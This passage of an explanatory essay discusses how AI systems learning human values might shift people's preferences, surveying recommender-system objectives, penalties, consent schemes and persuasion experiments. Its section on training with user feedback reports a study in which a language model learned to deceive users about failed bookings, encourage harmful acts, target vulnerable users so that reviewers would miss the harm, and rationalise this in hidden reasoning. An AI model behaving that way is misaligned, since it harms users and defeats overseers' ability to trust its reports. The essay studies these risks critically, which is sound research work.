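Dai's two-stage scheme, from the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, allows much longer reflection. The AI first learns how a person wants to live while working out their values. It then learns those values only from possible future lives that respect these wishes. For example, if someone wants to talk to friends and read philosophy without an AI trying to persuade them, the AI ignores any possible life in which it tries to do so.

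Shah replied that this is still ambitious value learning, with part of the structure written by hand. He compared it to AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go using a search method its designers had built in. In Dai's scheme, the handwritten part is the error model, which treats people's statements about how they want their lives to go as reliable. Shah considered this better than most error models and thought that, although it isn't exactly right, the result might be close enough to lead to a great future.

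The problems with questions return in the first stage. The same person might say yes to both "Do you want protection from persuasion?" and "Do you want to hear the best arguments?", though acting on one answer could lead to a very different life from acting on the other. The AI may also have an incentive to steer this stage towards surroundings in which people come to want things that are easy to provide. Designers could prevent that by fixing the first-stage answers before the AI starts, like the note written an hour ago, but then people couldn't change their answers if they discovered they had asked for the wrong kind of help.

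Still, the scheme requires fewer trustworthy answers. It is probably easier to ask people how they want to be helped than to ask what they think of every possible future. One participant in the discussion also hoped that, without outside pressure, the order in which he met new arguments would rarely decide whether he kept valuing something he cared about deeply. If he is right, most of the lives a person would choose should lead to similar values, and mistakes in the first stage would matter less.

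### Language models as interviewers

A language model can base each question on the last answer, so an interview with one is a chain of questions rather than a one-step hypothetical. Whether the model has an incentive to lead the user depends on how developers train it. If they use the interview to establish what the user wants, and score the model on how satisfied the user is with the result, training can favour questions that lead people towards wishes that are easy for the model to satisfy. This would be a form of the problem OpenAI had when users' ratings helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic. Scoring the model on how well it predicts choices the user made before the interview would remove much of this incentive, but only for questions on which such choices exist.

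The model could also predict a person's answers instead of asking. This avoids changing the person, but the predictions have to be accurate. The language model that Hong and Roth used as a judge often failed to match people's answers.

Developers can test whether a question's wording influences the answers by using Tversky and Kahneman's method of giving different wordings to similar groups. Twenty users for each wording would usually be enough to detect a question that moves the share of users who state A from 50% to 90%. Detecting smaller effects takes many more people. DeKay's comparison, which showed a gap of about 10 percentage points, had 477 participants who each made four choices. Such a test can show that the wording matters, but not which wording gives the right answer.

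An AI that uses its model of people only as a restriction may not need to know which answer is right. It could require an action to pass the approval threshold under every reasonable wording of the question. Neither programme in the disease problem would get majority approval under both wordings, so the AI would leave that choice to people. People would probably object to being lied to however the question was worded, and the AI could act on that objection without working out the rest of their values.

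## Limiting influence on what people value

A restriction based on approval has a weakness, because an AI can change what people approve of. Suppose a viewer rates quiet films and outrage clips on a scale from 0 to 10, and a month of watching clips every evening would change the ratings:

| | Quiet films | Outrage clips |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer now | 8 | 3 |
| Viewer after a month of clips | 4 | 9 |

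The present viewer rates the clips 3 and the films 8, so by those ratings a recommender should not show the clips. The later viewer rates the clips 9 and the films 4, and so would be glad of the change. The later viewer also enjoys their evenings slightly more than the present viewer does, 9 against 8, so a recommender that counts only satisfaction has an incentive to cause the change. Even exact knowledge of all four ratings would not determine which row an AI should use.

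Most of us probably side with the present viewer. But suppose the same numbers describe somebody who likes pop songs and would come to love opera after listening to it for a month. Many people would think the month worthwhile. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using the example of an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. They conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal structure alone.

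### Whose ratings count

Carroll and colleagues extend the usual model of an AI's decisions, in which one reward function applies throughout. In their version, a person has a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

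The designers then have to decide which cognitive state judges each step. One natural choice is to use the person as they are at that moment, so the AI maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where *H* is the number of steps it plans for. Suppose the viewer's tastes change all at once after 30 evenings of clips. Over *H* evenings, the films earn 8*H*. The clips earn 3 on each of the first 30 evenings and 9 after that, which comes to 9*H* − 180. A recommender that plans more than 180 evenings ahead will therefore convert the viewer. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a single, irreversible change. If the person's average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

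A recommender that plans less far ahead would protect this viewer, but shorter planning doesn't always help. Clickbait attracts people now but later makes them trust the recommender less. A short-sighted recommender keeps showing it, whereas one that plans further ahead has an incentive to stop. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. If the viewer would keep the same tastes and go on watching quiet films without the AI, the objectives give these results:

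| Objective | What the viewer gets | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by the person at each moment | Clips, if the AI plans over 180 evenings ahead | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Ratings by the person at the end | Clips, if it plans at least 30 evenings ahead | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Ratings by the person at the start | Films | People can't outgrow their old preferences |
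| Ratings by the person as they would have become without the AI | Films | The AI can't help people improve on that |
| Ratings at each moment, if preferences develop as they would without the AI | Films | The AI may be able to do very little |
| Tonight's rating only | Films | The AI ignores delayed harm, as with clickbait |
| Ratings by one version of the person that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Somebody has to choose that version |
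| No version of the person does worse than without the AI | Films | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Under the third objective, the AI's behavior depends on when it first meets the viewer. If they had met after the month of clips, the AI would have kept showing clips and tried to prevent a return to quiet films. The objective therefore isn't as safe as it looks, even though it gives the AI no credit for pleasing a changed person.

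This objective can also lead an AI to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the AI keeps encouraging him, because the earlier Derek would have wanted it to.

The last objective resembles the veto by plausible utility functions, with the person's possible selves as the candidates. A way of acting π passes only if

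$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward according to θ. The AI then looks for a policy that no other passing policy improves on for one self without making another worse off. The clips fail this test because the present viewer prefers films. A documentary that the present viewer would rate 9 and the later viewer 5 would pass, since both prefer it to a quiet film. In the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories, nothing passes except leaving him alone.

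Some current training methods resemble the first two objectives. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are usually rewarded for clicks, which reflect what the user wants at the time. Training a language model on human feedback typically uses judgements that people make after reading its answers. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it might be easier to soothe her worries about her health than to change her diet. Alice would end up truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

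They doubt that any definition of the best behaviour will work everywhere, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one. Their analysis also assumes that the AI already knows every reward function and how each action would change it. A real AI would have to learn both, as well as what would happen if it did nothing.

### Penalising changes in preference

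Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tried to learn how a recommender changes people's preferences. Their model infers users' preferences from records of what they were offered and what they chose, assuming a form of noisy rationality. It then predicts how those preferences would develop under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

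The designers still need to say which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points that they consider relatively safe. One is the user's initial preferences, *u*<sub>0</sub>. The other is how the preferences would develop if the user saw random recommendations, which they treat as a rough substitute for natural development. The recommender maximises the expected total of

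$$\hat r(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

The first term scores the item the user chose by their current preferences, and the other two score it by the reference points, weighted by ν<sub>1</sub> and ν<sub>2</sub>. If both weights are 1 and random recommendations would not change the viewer's tastes, a clip shown after the conversion scores 9 + 3 + 3 = 15. A film shown to the unconverted viewer scores 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, so the recommender no longer gains from converting the viewer.

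The researchers tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences would behave more predictably, which gave a recommender a reason to push people towards them. When the recommenders trained directly on these users, the average total scores were:

| Scored by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
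| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the current-preferences score by about 30% and greatly improved the other two. It also worked when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. The sum of the three true scores was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. However, the learned model estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but an approval threshold requires accurate scores. A designer who set the minimum at 5 would have approved the manipulative recommender.

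Random recommendations are also a questionable model of natural development. If most of the available videos were outrage clips, a random selection could convert the viewer too. The penalty is the same 15 points for the month of opera as for the month of clips, so the recommender will also avoid changes that people would welcome.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Instead of penalising every change, designers could prevent the AI from benefiting from the changes it causes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm it through deliberate influence. People's preferences are their main example. The AI scores each action *a* as though the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action *ā*. In simplified notation, the AI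 maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S_a,\ Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

where *Z* is the delicate part and *S* is everything else. If the default leaves the viewer's tastes unchanged, the recommender expects every clip to earn 3, however many it shows. It can't get the 9 by converting the viewer, so it shows films. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for leading questions, in which an AI follows what it would have learned under a default policy, fits the same pattern.

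In a small simulation, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent takes the long path because it scores the short one as though the person were still standing there.

The researchers also tried an agent that acted at random 10% of the time. If it accidentally pushed the person into the river, it then took the short path, because the person was no longer in the way. Similarly, a recommender of this kind would have no reason to convert the viewer, but if it did so by accident, it would go on to serve the new tastes because it would have no reason to undo the change.

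This approach doesn't require anyone to decide which preferences people ought to have, but it needs a model of cause and effect, including a prediction of how people's preferences would develop under the default. Experiments generally can't reveal the necessary effects over several steps without further assumptions, so the designers might have to rely on simulation. They also have to decide which parts of the world count as delicate.

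A more basic problem is that an AI can change people without any incentive to do so. Suppose the viewer already rated clips 8.5 and films 8. A recommender designed only to please them tonight would show clips, and a month later they might no longer love quiet films. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), which Armstrong co-wrote, describes how this can become a runaway loop, since preferences affect behaviour and behaviour affects preferences.

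Farquhar and colleagues found such an effect in their second simulation, where users become more interested in the topics they see. Their objective slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. The objective makes an AI safe only if influence it has no reason to seek is unlikely to do harm, a property they call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. That seems less convincing if many people get advice from the same few AI systems, which could all push in one direction.

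### Asking people how they want to change

None of these proposals distinguishes changes in preference that people would welcome from changes they wouldn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender can tell them apart only by learning what people think of their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually got him to enjoy mushrooms would be helping him, while one that kept his tastes as they were would leave him stuck with a preference he doesn't want.

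People also care about how their preferences change. The viewer might be happy to discover a new kind of film through a friend or a book, but object to a company choosing each evening's video to lead them to it. Ashton and Franklin count deliberately changing someone's preferences without their permission as manipulation. They don't think manipulation has to be hidden, since we can know how a technique works and still fall for it.

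They propose that the recommender predict how its recommendations would change a person and ask for consent beforehand. Film classifications similarly warn people about a film's content before they watch it. The recommender could tell the viewer that a month of these clips would probably make them enjoy quiet films less, and ask whether they want that. The viewer would probably refuse, while the pop fan might happily agree to the opera. This requires the AI to predict the change in preferences fairly accurately, but not to determine which preferences are better.

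Asking the viewer about every recommendation would be too burdensome, so a practical system would have to predict most of the answers. An imprecise model may be good enough for this, since it could be badly wrong about how much the viewer likes a particular film and still correctly predict that they don't want to become angrier. The wording of the question could influence the answer here too, particularly if the AI called the clips "engaging" or "addictive".

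Ashton and Franklin also point out that an AI required to respect people's meta-preferences could get around this by changing those first. It might spend a week persuading the viewer that only snobs worry about their taste in videos, and then ask for consent. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but nobody knows how easily an AI could shift them. Designers could freeze people's initial meta-preferences, but the AI would then ignore any sincere change of mind about what sort of person to be, much as it would if it locked in their initial preferences.

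A partial answer is to also require consent for changes to people's meta-preferences, while letting people revise them after influences the AI did not choose. The AI would have to track which influences were its own. That is feasible for an AI that recommends videos but much harder for an assistant people talk to every day.

### Steering people towards a synthesised utility function

Armstrong's research agenda, by contrast, suggests that some influence on a person's values might be desirable. Since people tend to reject a machine's account of their values, the AI might construct a first version of *U*<sub>H</sub> and refine it together with the person. Armstrong adds that if we were confident that *U*<sub>H</sub> was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person's preferences towards it.

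When a commenter asked why anybody would want that, Armstrong answered that our preferences are inconsistent, and that if we were told our true preferences, we would likely insist on something slightly different. The commenter suggested letting people do so and adjust *U*<sub>H</sub> as they like. The commenter argued that people might learn over time that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them well, but that if they discovered it was manipulating them, they might trust it less and rebel more.

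Another objection applies even if people never find out. A person's disagreement is evidence about whether the AI's model is wrong. Suppose 10% of the AI's claims about a person's values are mistaken, and the person objects to 80% of the mistaken claims and, out of contrariness, to 20% of the correct ones. Of 100 claims, they object to 8 mistaken and 18 correct ones, so an objection raises the chance of a mistake from 10% to about 31%. Most objections still come from contrariness, as Armstrong expects, but they are worth investigating. If the AI steers the person until they agree with everything, their agreement no longer provides any information, and the 8 mistakes they would have caught become part of their values.

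Armstrong might reply that his suggestion applies only once we are confident in *U*<sub>H</sub>. But a real AI would have only the approximation *V*<sub>H</sub>, and people's objections are one of the few ways to find errors in that approximation. If *U*<sub>H</sub> is constructed, as he believes, a person who prefers a slightly different version also isn't necessarily making a mistake that needs correcting. His suggestion is tentative, though, and much of the rest of his agenda is meant to stop an AI from influencing the values it is learning.

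### What training on user feedback can teach

An AI doesn't need a theory of human values to start influencing people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation:

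| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Not reporting that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience in the short term | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

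These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first three settings they went beyond flattery, because the model affected what people did or whether they knew what had happened.

In a further test, only some of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of all users, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with almost everyone else. If the model harmed exactly those 2%, a reviewer who read 20 random conversations would have a 67% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. A restriction based on what the average user approves of could also fail, because the harm depends on who is reading the answer.

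Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

They also let the trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often the models convinced themselves that the rewarded action was justified. This is a problem for Christiano's proposal to ask an AI what it is trying to achieve, because an AI with distorted reasoning could give a reassuring answer without maintaining an elaborate set of lies.

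The simulation probably made it easier for the model to pick which users to manipulate. The background information for the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The researchers also admit that their setting for advice on harmful behaviour was unrealistic. The results therefore show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but they don't measure how often it happens with real users. The model is old and weak by current standards, but the researchers expected more powerful training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

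### How well language models can persuade

More recent evidence comes from conversations with real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

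The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them returned for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their earlier conversations.

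| Human persuaders | Change compared with the control group | Extra change achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the last experiment, which measured behaviour instead of opinions, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

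The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took around 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

This suggests a restriction that needs no model of human values. Developers could limit how much an AI writes when someone is deciding how to vote or where to give money. The rule would be blunt, since longer answers can also help people understand a subject. The restricted AI also still persuaded people about as well as some of the best debaters in the world. But an AI couldn't get around the limit by changing what the person wants.

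The experiments show that an AI can change people's opinions and donations in an ordinary conversation. This makes Armstrong's worry about an AI that could convince anyone in a pleasant hour more plausible, though these effects were far smaller than that. Persuasion is also not necessarily manipulation. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, and someone who supports a policy after learning more about it may have kept all their old values. Nor do the experiments show that an AI would try to persuade people without being told to.

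### Written rules and tests

AI companies also write rules about how their models may influence people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models prohibits techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must not steer users to serve its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising facts selectively.

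Unlike a learned restriction, a written rule can be criticized publicly before anyone applies it. It also stays the same when a particular user's preferences change, so an AI can't weaken it by persuading that user to approve of more. However, a language model has to interpret words such as "exploit" and "weakness" using what it has learned about people. Training can also work against the rules, as it did when OpenAI's update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

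Rules about how an AI may influence people are least useful against gradual change. Each outrage clip might be genuine and honestly labelled, and the recommender might be designed only to please the viewer. Anthropic's disclosure test could still help, but only if the AI had predicted how a month of clips would change the viewer. Written rules and learned models therefore seem to work best together. The rules can exclude deception and pressure whatever the user's current preferences are, while the model predicts how the user would change and whether they would object.

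Developers also need tests that can detect harmful influence. Williams and colleagues gave their manipulative models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the models often scored no worse than before the harmful training. Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues measure how much an AI can change people's views, but a ten-point change could come from good evidence or from exploiting someone's fears.

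A better test would measure people's values as well as their opinions, before the conversation and again some weeks later. It would ask participants beforehand which changes they would welcome, and report the results for vulnerable people separately. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20, so the testers would have to recruit more of them deliberately. The first rounds would have to use simulated users, because nobody should expose vulnerable people to an AI that may harm them. These simulations would again depend on a model of how people change.
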